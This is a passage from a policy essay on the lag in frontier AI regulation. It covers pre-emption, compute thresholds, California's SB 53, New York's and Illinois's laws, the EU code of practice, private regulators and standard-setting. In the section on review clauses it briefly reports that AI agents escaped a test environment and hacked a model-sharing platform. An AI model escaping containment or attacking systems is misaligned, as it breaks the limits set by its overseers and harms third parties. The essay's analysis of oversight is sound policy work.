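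Congress could settle the matter by statute, but its members disagree about what pre-emption should do. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, independent auditing and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). States could still regulate how people use AI and protect minors. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). In November Trahan called for the reverse, "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but not stricter ones. Someone would then have to decide which laws are stricter, which is difficult when one state requires more audits and another requires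 faster incident reports.

The conflict may be more a result of federal delay than a cause of it. States moved first because Congress had not acted, and their laws have given Congress a reason to act. Pre-emption could shorten the lag if it came with strong federal rules, because developers would have one set of duties nationwide. It would lengthen the lag if Congress removed the state laws years before replacing them.

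### Rivalry between countries

A government that sees AI as a source of economic and military strength may hesitate to slow its own developers, especially if it thinks other countries will not slow theirs. Bengio and colleagues describe this trade-off, which resembles the pressure on competing companies. They add that strict rules in one country may drive firms to another. Few governments face the problem acutely, because AI development is so concentrated. By one count they cite, the United States produced 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 and China 24.2%.

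There is little evidence that rivalry delays particular rules. Bengio and colleagues say only that countries "may face" the trade-off. Officials have reason to mention China whether or not it influenced their decision, because the argument is popular and hard to disprove. China has also published its own safety governance framework, so it would be wrong to assume that it is doing nothing.

Rivalry can make a government act faster, as the June directive against foreign nationals' use of Fable 5 suggests. Fear of other countries may therefore speed up export and security controls while slowing domestic safety rules.

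### Rules tied to measures that developers outgrow

Legislators need to define which models a rule covers, and many do so by the amount of computation used in training. Developers can estimate this amount before training begins, and it has tended to rise with a model's abilities. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations. It counts the original training run and any later "substantial modification", but not the computation a model uses to answer questions.

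That omission matters when a model reasons for longer before it answers. Consider a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Its developer trains it on 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, while running the model takes two:

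- Training takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁴ = 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the model stays below the threshold.
- An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 10³ = 2 × 10¹⁴ operations.
- If the model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, it uses about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, a hundred times as many.

The model may now solve problems that it previously got wrong, but its total training computation has not changed, so the Act's duties still do not apply. Adding the computation from every answer to that total would not be a good solution, because it would take two billion of the longer answers to reach the threshold, and by then the total would mainly measure the model's popularity.

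Trahan's summary says that a new official in the Commerce Department could raise the threshold by rule, but it mentions no power to lower it. Raising the threshold would help keep the rule from gradually covering models that are no longer near the frontier. The cost of training the largest models has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year, according to Bengio and colleagues. If computation grows at least that fast, a developer that now uses a tenth of the threshold will pass it in under two years. But when a model below the threshold becomes dangerous because it reasons for longer, the official would need to lower the threshold or use another measure.

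The gap is probably smaller than in this example. Teaching a model to reason well takes further training, which may count towards the total. The richest developers are also likely to exceed 10²⁶ operations with at least one model, which would give the whole company duties such as publishing a safety framework. The models most likely to fall outside the rules are those of smaller developers and the smaller models of large ones. A threshold that is easy to check may still be better, even if it misses some of these models, than a test of dangerous abilities whose result the parties dispute.

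### Built-in slowness or political choice

These causes support two readings of the lag. The first is that slowness is part of lawmaking and often useful. Margan writes of a "planned and constructive lag", during which regulators weigh safety against innovation and find out whether a technology will last. Rules for a technology that soon disappears are wasted work. Delay can also help secure democratic consent. Verfassungsblog notes that the EU could adapt the AI Act faster by delegating more power to the Commission, but that this would somewhat weaken democratic legitimacy, even though Parliament and the Council could still object. But Margan doubts that waiting suits AI, because a rule may be irrelevant by the time it comes into force.

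In the other reading, governments are slow because people with power prefer it or have other priorities. The best evidence is the American testing centre, which has a budget of only $10 million and no permanent director, though no principle of good lawmaking requires either. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, so Congress already has a remedy available.

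Cases in which governments moved fast help test these explanations. The export directive on Fable 5 was quick because nobody had to vote on it, but it was too blunt, which is the kind of mistake slower procedures are supposed to prevent.

The EU offers a better comparison, because the same institutions spent more than three years on the AI Act but only about eight months on the 2026 amendment. The amendment was much narrower, and everyone was under pressure because the dates it postponed were approaching. It also faced less organised opposition, since it mostly gave companies more time. The formal procedure therefore cannot explain all of the original delay, much of which came from the size of the task and from disagreement.

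The White House has also acted quickly without Congress, but the effects are less certain. A year after the executive order on state laws, neither Congress nor the courts had settled whether federal policy overrides those laws. In September President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. In early November, according to ABC News, his administration had still not said how it would monitor the companies.

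So governments can act quickly when they already have the power, or when those who could block a measure have no strong reason to. Some deliberation is worth the time it takes, but years of delay on frontier models mostly come from disagreement and low priority, which people can change. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on a handful of fast cases, which show that speed is possible but not how common it is.

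### Which causes trust could ease

More trust helps when a party holds back because it lacks reliable information about another. It helps much less when the parties understand each other but want different things. For example, Leading the Future and Public First could agree on every fact about a model and still want opposite laws.

The table applies only when the trust is deserved, because a regulator who trusts a careless developer will ask fewer questions and may take longer to notice problems.

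| Cause | Could better trust ease it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | Partly | Developers may share more with a body that has shown it can keep secrets, but they cannot share what they do not know. |
| Disputed facts and the evidence dilemma | Partly | Tests that all sides accept can settle what a model does, but not how much risk is acceptable. |
| Fear of rivals | Partly | Proof that a rival is also holding back removes one reason to hurry, but being first still pays. |
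| Outgrown measures | A little | Developers could warn officials that a threshold no longer works, but someone with authority still has to change it. |
| Blocked votes | No | A legislator can accept all the evidence and still oppose the bill. |
| Lack of staff and money | No | Only a budget and competent management can provide them. |
| Lobbying and other opposed interests | No | Companies that would lose from a rule have reason to fight it even if they trust the regulator. |
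| Conflict between federal and state governments | Hardly | The dispute is about who has the power to make rules, which only Congress or the courts can settle. |

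## Deciding what to put in law and what to leave to faster instruments

Better trust does little to move a blocked bill, so it helps to write laws that legislatures rarely have to amend. Such laws usually set duties and powers in the statute and leave the details to an instrument that can be changed within months. It is difficult to decide who should control that instrument. An agency, a committee of experts and the company itself can all revise a safety threshold faster than a legislature, but the company has the most to gain from a lenient one.

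Some matters require a statute. An agency cannot give itself the power to impose fines, and a voluntary code cannot override a contract that forbids an employee to talk to officials. Test methods belong in faster instruments, because a good test for one model may be too easy for its successor.

| Matter | Where it fits best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Duties to assess risks, publish results and be truthful | Statute | They make sense for any model, and the company cannot waive them. |
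| Powers to demand documents, test models and impose fines | Statute | Only a legislature can grant them. |
| Protection for employees who report problems | Statute | It has to override private contracts. |
| Which models the law covers | A starting threshold in the statute, which an agency can change | The right number moves with the technology, but companies need to know whether it applies to them. |
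| How to test, and what a report must contain | Agency rules, a code or a technical standard | Methods go out of date within a few releases. |
| Safeguards for a particular model | The company's own framework, above a legal minimum | The company knows the model best, but should not choose the minimum. |

### California's SB 53

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a strict bill that would have put duties on developers, computing providers and auditors. He then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which built its advice around the phrase "trust but verify". On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS, mistakenly gives SB 53's start date as January 2027, which is when New York's law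 starts.

The text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must:

- publish a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, sets thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors, and then follow it;
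- review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons;
- publish a report with each new or substantially modified model that summarises its risk assessments (a system card will do);
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about these risks or about its compliance;
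- give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, without retaliation.

California's statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The statute does not limit how much of this risk a company may take. It requires the company to write and follow its own policy, which serves as the faster instrument.

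The company can change its framework quickly, but its lawyers now have a reason to keep it vague. Releasing a model after skipping a test would violate a promise to complete three named tests first, but almost nothing would violate a promise of "appropriate testing".

Enforcement is fairly weak. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the civil penalty, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, that is less than an hour's revenue. The penalty clause also mentions only large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a basic report and report serious incidents, but the clause sets no penalty for failing to do so.

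Brookings observes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do. This is still a modest gain, because a company that abandoned its framework before 2026 risked only embarrassment. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the approach by arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Politics probably mattered as much, since CSIS finds that the stricter state bills failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law.

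### What California still has to decide

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, presents SB 53 as a way around the evidence dilemma. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, public bodies check the claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better laws. One member of the writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which has to carry out the law, and another has joined Anthropic, one of the companies it regulates.

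Singer and colleagues say California still has to settle which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. They also want the state to build up its capacity to evaluate models and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

The level of detail in companies' frameworks may matter most. If California accepts general descriptions, the Attorney General will seldom be able to prove that a company broke its own framework. But SB 53 gives officials little power to require more detail. The only rule-making power it grants over developers lets the Office of Emergency Services accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting in place of the state's own. Officials could publish guidance on what a good framework contains, but companies could ignore it.

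SB 53 is also better at securing trust than verification. It creates no inspections, and a requirement for independent audits from 2030 was removed from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Attorney General can punish false statements, but to discover them the state depends heavily on employees who come forward and on outsiders who compare public documents. The law gives those employees unusually good protection. Once they show that a report contributed to their punishment, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report.

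### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act has much the same content as California's law, but its requirements can be updated through a regulator's rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, objecting that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's financial regulator received broad authority to make and enforce rules. A new office within the regulator will do this work, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). As in California, large developers have the heaviest duties, and they will have to follow the frameworks they publish (Davis Polk, 2026). The law applies from 1 January 2027.

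New York can therefore fill in details without another vote, which California mostly cannot do. The benefit depends on whether a regulator of banks and insurers can hire people who understand frontier models. CSIS also identifies a weakness in New York's law, which dropped the whistleblower protections that were in an earlier version.

Illinois's law, SB 315, goes further in checking developers' safety practices by requiring an independent audit every year (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, saying that Congress and the president should pass something similar (quoted in Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). By default, an Illinois law passed in the spring takes effect on the following 1 January, so its duties have probably not begun either. As of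 early December 2026, California's law is therefore likely the only one of the three in force.

### The European code of practice

The EU stated duties briefly in its AI Act and left the detail to a code of practice. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The law presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

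CSIS cites a May 2026 count by the research group Epoch AI, which found three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. By this count, the EU's strictest duties reached about six times as many models as SB 53. Both numbers are probably too low, because developers seldom publish how much computation they used and Epoch can list only the models whose computation it can estimate.

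Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories to its safety chapter commit to a framework much like California's, but covering more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. They also commit to outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator is available. Industry objected that outside evaluation, even with these exceptions, went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the drafting groups, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

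Signing the code is voluntary. Meta declined when it appeared in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A provider that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show the Commission how it does so, whereas a signatory can point to the code. This makes the code stronger than ordinary soft law, but it is weaker than a harmonised standard because following it creates no legal presumption of compliance.

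The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million.

The AI Office has so far used only the mildest of its powers. On 24 August it sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission does not appear to have fined any provider by early December, but four months is little time to prepare a fine that would survive in court. A more serious worry is that the unit responsible for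 evaluating models had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The code also shows how long a faster instrument can take. It appeared 363 days after the Act, which is less than a third of the time the Act itself took but long enough for between three and four releases at about one every 100 days. The code missed its deadline of 2 May 2025 by ten weeks, and companies had only 23 days to study the final text before their duties began. The AI Office can start a revision without new legislation, but each company then has to decide whether to accept the new version.

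### Soft law without a statute

Some scholars would rely less on statutes. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Gary Marchant argues that soft law is easy to try out and abandon and can cross borders, while statutes can take decades. Marchant took part in discussions about nanotechnology in which some people insisted that only binding law would be enough. Fifteen years later, the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology.

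Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, adds that binding rules rarely change once they exist. A Deloitte survey found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated and 17% had been updated only once. Some old rules still work well, but these figures count against any plan that assumes agencies will routinely revise their rules. Thierer also stresses that companies under soft law can still face lawsuits, product recalls and penalties for deception.

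The evidence on whether soft law delivers what it promises is much less encouraging. Some of the best comes from Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, who collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI and compared them on more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they met their commitments, and the mechanisms in the remaining 210 or so may not work. The sample predates most frontier safety frameworks and mixes important programmes with trivial ones, so it is better evidence about soft law in general than about frontier developers.

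The closest frontier example is the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, in which 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. CSIS cites a tracker that graded companies on how well they kept these commitments, giving Anthropic a B− and the other leading developers a C or worse. It also cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven firms reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks. Campaigning organisations produced both assessments and chose the criteria, so the exact grades mean little. Still, the results would probably have been better if most companies had fully kept their promises. The White House accord of September 2026 also relies on voluntary commitments.

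Marchant argues that soft law works when someone can enforce it indirectly. Leading journals, for example, refuse to publish stem cell research that does not follow agreed standards, and scientists need to publish. Insurers could refuse to cover AI companies that ignore a code, and courts could treat the code as a measure of reasonable care. Marchant accepts that this is harder when following a guideline would cost companies money. A guideline to delay a profitable model would do that, and the developer's customers may well want the model sooner.

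Thierer's own principles also weaken the case for soft law here, because he thinks that formal regulation, even prohibition, is most justified for harms that are catastrophic, irreversible or immediate. Frontier AI laws focus on catastrophic risk, although people disagree about how likely it is. Soft law therefore seems more suitable for working out how to test a model than for deciding whether a developer has to test it.

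### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a different division of labour in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of some risk, and licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve them. Each developer must buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government audits them and withdraws licences from those that fail.

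A private regulator could pay salaries that attract people from AI companies and could change a test without a public consultation. This would help with two causes of the lag, the shortage of skilled officials and the slowness of rule-making. The government would still have to supervise a few regulators, but not every technical decision.

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, adapted the idea. The original bill would have had the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a developer sued over an injury or property damage could have used its certificate as a defence. That might have attracted companies, but it would have shifted the losses from a certifier's mistakes to the people harmed. California, New York and Illinois instead built their frontier laws around transparency.

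Competition for clients may also reward lenient regulators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. The danger is greater in a market with so few customers. If six developers divide their business among three regulators, a regulator that loses one client may lose half its income.

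For catastrophic risks, the government would also struggle to judge regulators by their results. Suppose it wants the chance of a catastrophe to stay below 0.1% per developer per year, but a lax regulator allows 1%. If that regulator oversees five developers for five years (25 developer-years) and the risks are independent, the chance of no catastrophe is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%. With a regulator that met the target, it would be 0.999²⁵, or about 98%. So even a regulator that allowed ten times the target risk would usually oversee no catastrophes. The government would have to judge regulators by their methods instead, which requires the expertise that this arrangement was supposed to make unnecessary. A market of this kind is more promising for frequent, measurable failures, such as how often a safeguard lets through forbidden requests.

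### Review dates, delegated powers and expiry clauses

Whichever instrument a legislature chooses, some of the statute will go out of date. A review clause requires someone to check it on a schedule. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to report every year, first by 1 January 2027, on whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Among other things, the department must consider whether outsiders could verify who falls under a new definition.

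The threshold does need updating. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that it would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, even though US government testing found them far easier to hijack than comparable American ones. But the department can only recommend a change. If it proposed a new threshold in January 2027, the Legislature would normally pass a bill by September, and an ordinary bill would take effect in January 2028, a year and nearly four releases after the recommendation. An urgency bill would be quicker, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

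Reviews of a law can also miss the provision that needs changing. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California decided the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage, and it is not one of the three definitions reviewed each year. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the original one.

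Delegated powers allow rules to be changed without a new legislative vote. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, and can designate an individual model below the threshold as a systemic risk. California considered a similar but more cautious approach. CSIS describes an early draft of SB 53 in which the Attorney General would have reported on dangerous smaller developers, but adding them to the law would have required another statute, a more democratic but much slower process.

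These powers fail when nobody uses them, or when an agency under pressure uses them to weaken a rule. In the United States they may also fail in court, because since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. A federal law on frontier AI should therefore state which terms an agency may redefine, and in which direction. It should do the same for dates. The EU had to pass an amendment to postpone its high-risk rules because the dates were in the AI Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and complains that the EU mainly gave itself more time. An agency could have postponed the rules faster, but companies would then have lobbied it for delays.

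An expiry clause is harsher, because the rule ends unless legislators renew it. It clears away obsolete rules, but a deadlocked legislature can let a useful one lapse by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects American companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats, expired on 30 September 2025 during a budget dispute. Congress revived it in mid-November, but only for a few months. Frequent renewals can also become a formality.

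The main consideration in deciding which parts of a law should expire is who benefits if Congress does nothing. The draft federal bill of June 2026 would have overridden state laws on model development for only three years. Companies that wanted a single national rule would then have had to persuade Congress to renew the override, while supporters of state laws could have waited. If the developers' safety duties expired instead, the companies could wait. An expiry clause is therefore safer on the part of a law that well-organised interests want to keep, because they are the most likely to get a renewal through Congress.

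## Writing shared standards

When a statute requires developers to assess risks but doesn't specify a method, each developer chooses its own. Two companies can then both report that their models are safe and mean different things by it. A technical standard specifies the method, so that a developer, a rival and a regulator can run the same checks and compare their findings. This makes claims easier to verify, but if the method is weak, everyone who relies on the standard makes the same mistake.

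### The European route

Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. Private standards bodies write these, and the European Commission decides whether they gain legal effect. The first one for the AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management systems, the internal procedures that a provider uses to make sure its AI systems comply. It went through five stages:

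1. The Commission requested standards for particular parts of the law. It sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies, on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.
2. A joint committee called JTC 21 wrote a draft. National standards bodies appoint its experts. Commission officials attend and explain the law, but they do not vote or write the text.
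3. CEN and CENELEC opened the draft to public comment on 30 October 2025, the date given in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* (2026).
4. The national bodies voted on the final text. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the vote closed on 11 June 2026.
5. The Commission assessed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the listing to 14 October 2026.

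Listing a standard creates a presumption of compliance, a kind of trust that the law requires of regulators, so a great deal depends on the Commission's assessment. If Parliament or a member state later objects to a standard, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the listing.

These five stages took 1,241 days, long enough for about twelve model releases at one every 100 days. The public enquiry opened only after 892 days. The enquiry and vote took another 224 days, and the listing took 125.

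### Missed deadlines

The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025. In June 2025 it updated its request and moved the deadline to August, which CEN and CENELEC also missed. According to the European Parliament's timeline, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the Act in October 2026. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 under development, but the published ones include technical reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

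The risk management standard is among those still missing. The German standards body, DIN (2026), held its public enquiry on the draft from 11 September to 11 November 2026. If the remaining stages take as long as they did for EN 18286, the Commission will list the standard in late August 2027, leaving companies about three months before the postponed rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply.

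All this work concerns high-risk systems. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, and it pointed their providers to the code of practice instead. If it made a request in January 2027 and the process took as long as it did for high-risk systems, the first standard for frontier models would arrive in May 2030.

The delay arose partly because the Commission requested the standards almost 14 months before the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal, so the committee began work on a law that was still changing. The subject was also unusual. Earlier harmonised standards dealt mainly with physical safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) cites researchers who found that the AI Act is the first law to use such standards for fundamental rights. It is much harder for a committee to agree on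 how much bias a hiring system may have than on how easily a toy may catch fire.

The committee could not adopt an existing international standard either. The European Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management systems, and concluded that its aim and its idea of risk were too different from the Act's. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together, so publishing on time would have meant publishing poor standards.

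In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the drafting of standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the standards ready by the end of 2026. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, CEN and CENELEC could also skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next edition. They had already postponed new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

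The small drafting group is the more promising measure because drafting caused most of the delay. Skipping the vote saves less time and removes a check on the text, and national bodies voted on EN 18286 anyway.

The AI Act also lets the European Commission write its own "common specifications". In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate, but that does little to help when standards are late.

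### Starting from a government draft

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to shorten the drafting stage. Under a pilot project that began in March 2025, NIST collects suggestions, publishes an outline, writes a "zero draft" and revises it after public comment. It then offers the revised draft to a private standards body, so that its committee can start with a fairly complete text. People who can't spend years on a committee can still influence the text.

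NIST chose two topics, documentation and testing. It published the first draft on documentation in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. The draft came about 16 months after the project started, compared with 29 months from the European request to the public enquiry. The comparison favours NIST, because its topic is narrower and following the result gives nobody a legal presumption. The draft must still go through a standards body, which may change it. NIST has published only an outline on testing.

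### Reporting templates

A reporting template can be ready sooner than a standard test, because the parties only have to agree on what a developer discloses about its own test. NIST's documentation draft works this way, with lists of fields that public documents about models and datasets should or could include. A template for dangerous-capability tests would need at least the following:

- the exact version of the model, and whether its safeguards were on;
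- the tools, time and number of attempts that the testers allowed;
- who took part, and whom or what the developer compared them with;
- the result that would have counted as dangerous, and when the developer chose it;
- the result itself, with its margin of error.

Anthropic's exercise on crop disease, in which six teams worked for 16 hours, shows why these fields matter. If a competitor reported a similar exercise with 40 people working alone for a week, a template would not make the two results comparable, but it would let readers see that they were not. A template also doesn't improve a poor test, since a developer can choose an easy test and still fill in every field truthfully.

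### What the companies' frameworks have in common

Developers' safety frameworks have become more alike without a standards committee. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies that 12 companies had published by December 2025, fewer than the 20 that signed the Seoul commitments.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards when a model is deployed | 12 |
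| Accountability, such as internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that tries to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The companies agree most on measures that let them keep releasing models and least on those that might stop a release or reveal a problem. Five of the twelve policies include no commitment to bring out a model's full abilities in testing. Without one, a reassuring result may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough to find what the model can do.

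These counts show whether a policy covers a subject, not how strictly. Eleven of the twelve policies cover biological or chemical weapons, but the companies measure the danger differently. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with a world without generative AI. Microsoft uses four levels, which depend partly on the user's expertise. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's.

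The policies also keep changing. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions, up to 3.4. That is far faster than any standards committee works, but a threshold that one company can change alone is not a shared standard. The frameworks are better used as a starting point for a shared standard, since they show where companies already agree.

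### From a vague requirement to a testable one

Microsoft's framework rates a model's danger as high if, among other things, it gives "a meaningful uplift" to a moderately skilled person who is trying to develop and deliver a known weapon. Two honest testers could disagree about almost every part of this. The European Commission's checklist for harmonised standards asks for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and for tests that others can reproduce. A hypothetical standard could meet those criteria as follows:

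- The testers recruit 200 people who have science degrees but no training in the relevant laboratory work, and assign them at random to two groups of 100.
- Both groups can use the internet. One can also use the model, with its safeguards switched off.
- Everyone plans a harmless procedure that requires similar skills. Experts grade the plans against a fixed list without knowing who had the model.
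- The limit is a rise of 15 percentage points in the share of people who succeed.

Suppose 10 of 100 people succeed without the model and 28 of 100 with it. The difference is 18 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.10 × 0.90/100 + 0.28 × 0.72/100), or about 5.4 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly 7 to 29 points, so the true effect could be above or below the limit.

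The standard therefore also needs a rule on who has the burden of proof. This model passes if the developer has to add safeguards only when the test proves a rise of more than 15 points, but it fails on the same data if the developer has to add them unless the test rules out such a rise.

For catastrophic risks, the stricter rule is better because it is more cautious and encourages larger tests. A small test can hardly prove anything, so under the stricter rule it leaves the safeguards in place, and a developer that wants to remove them has a reason to run a large one. Under the lenient rule, the developer benefits from running a small test instead.

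Even this version requires some judgement, because the harmless task may be a poor substitute for the dangerous one and no experiment can show that 15 points is the right limit. But the parties can now debate a limit that everyone can see, rather than what "meaningful" means.

### Large firms on the committee

Whoever writes the standard also chooses that limit, or decides not to set one. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched online for people who said they took part in JTC 21 and found 143. Of these, 78 (55%) worked for corporations or consultancies, 23 for universities or think tanks, and 13 for civil society groups. Large companies with branches in several countries can join several national delegations. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager.

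In January 2025 the European Commission accepted that industry held a majority on the standards committee. A year later, it cited a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. Neither count is reliable. The campaigners' count included only people who advertise their role, and the questionnaire may not have reached everyone. Outsiders cannot settle the question because CEN and CENELEC do not publish the experts' affiliations and the Commission says it has no access to them.

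A headcount would not measure influence in any case, because a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first draft, and the others then have to argue for changes. However, an association of small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU pays ANEC about €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, not only AI.

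The Commission reasonably argues that standards need industry's expertise. It rejects applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to standard-setting, because they would exclude every AI provider. A simple first step would be to publish participants' affiliations, which would exclude nobody and let outsiders judge how far to trust the standards. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* notes that the EU's top court has required public access to finished harmonised standards but has not ruled on minutes or lists of participants. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

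### Standards for paperwork

When a standards committee cannot agree on a result, it can usually still agree on a procedure. DIN's *AI Risk Management* describes a draft that tells providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two companies could both follow it fully and accept very different risks. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that this focus on process tends to make outcomes harder to enforce.

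EN 18286 has a similar weakness. In its checklist, the Commission prefers requirements about a product's properties to requirements about the company behind it, but a quality management standard is mostly about the company. The committee had little choice, since the AI Act requires a quality management system. Good procedures probably prevent some failures, and an inspector can check them fairly easily, but a certificate for them is only evidence that the company is organised and doesn't indicate whether its model is safe.

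The committee is only partly to blame. How much risk the public should bear is a political question, and private experts have no mandate to answer it. A legislature or regulator could set a limit on that risk and let the committee specify how to measure it. If neither does, the committee will probably write a standard for paperwork.

### Tests that models outgrow

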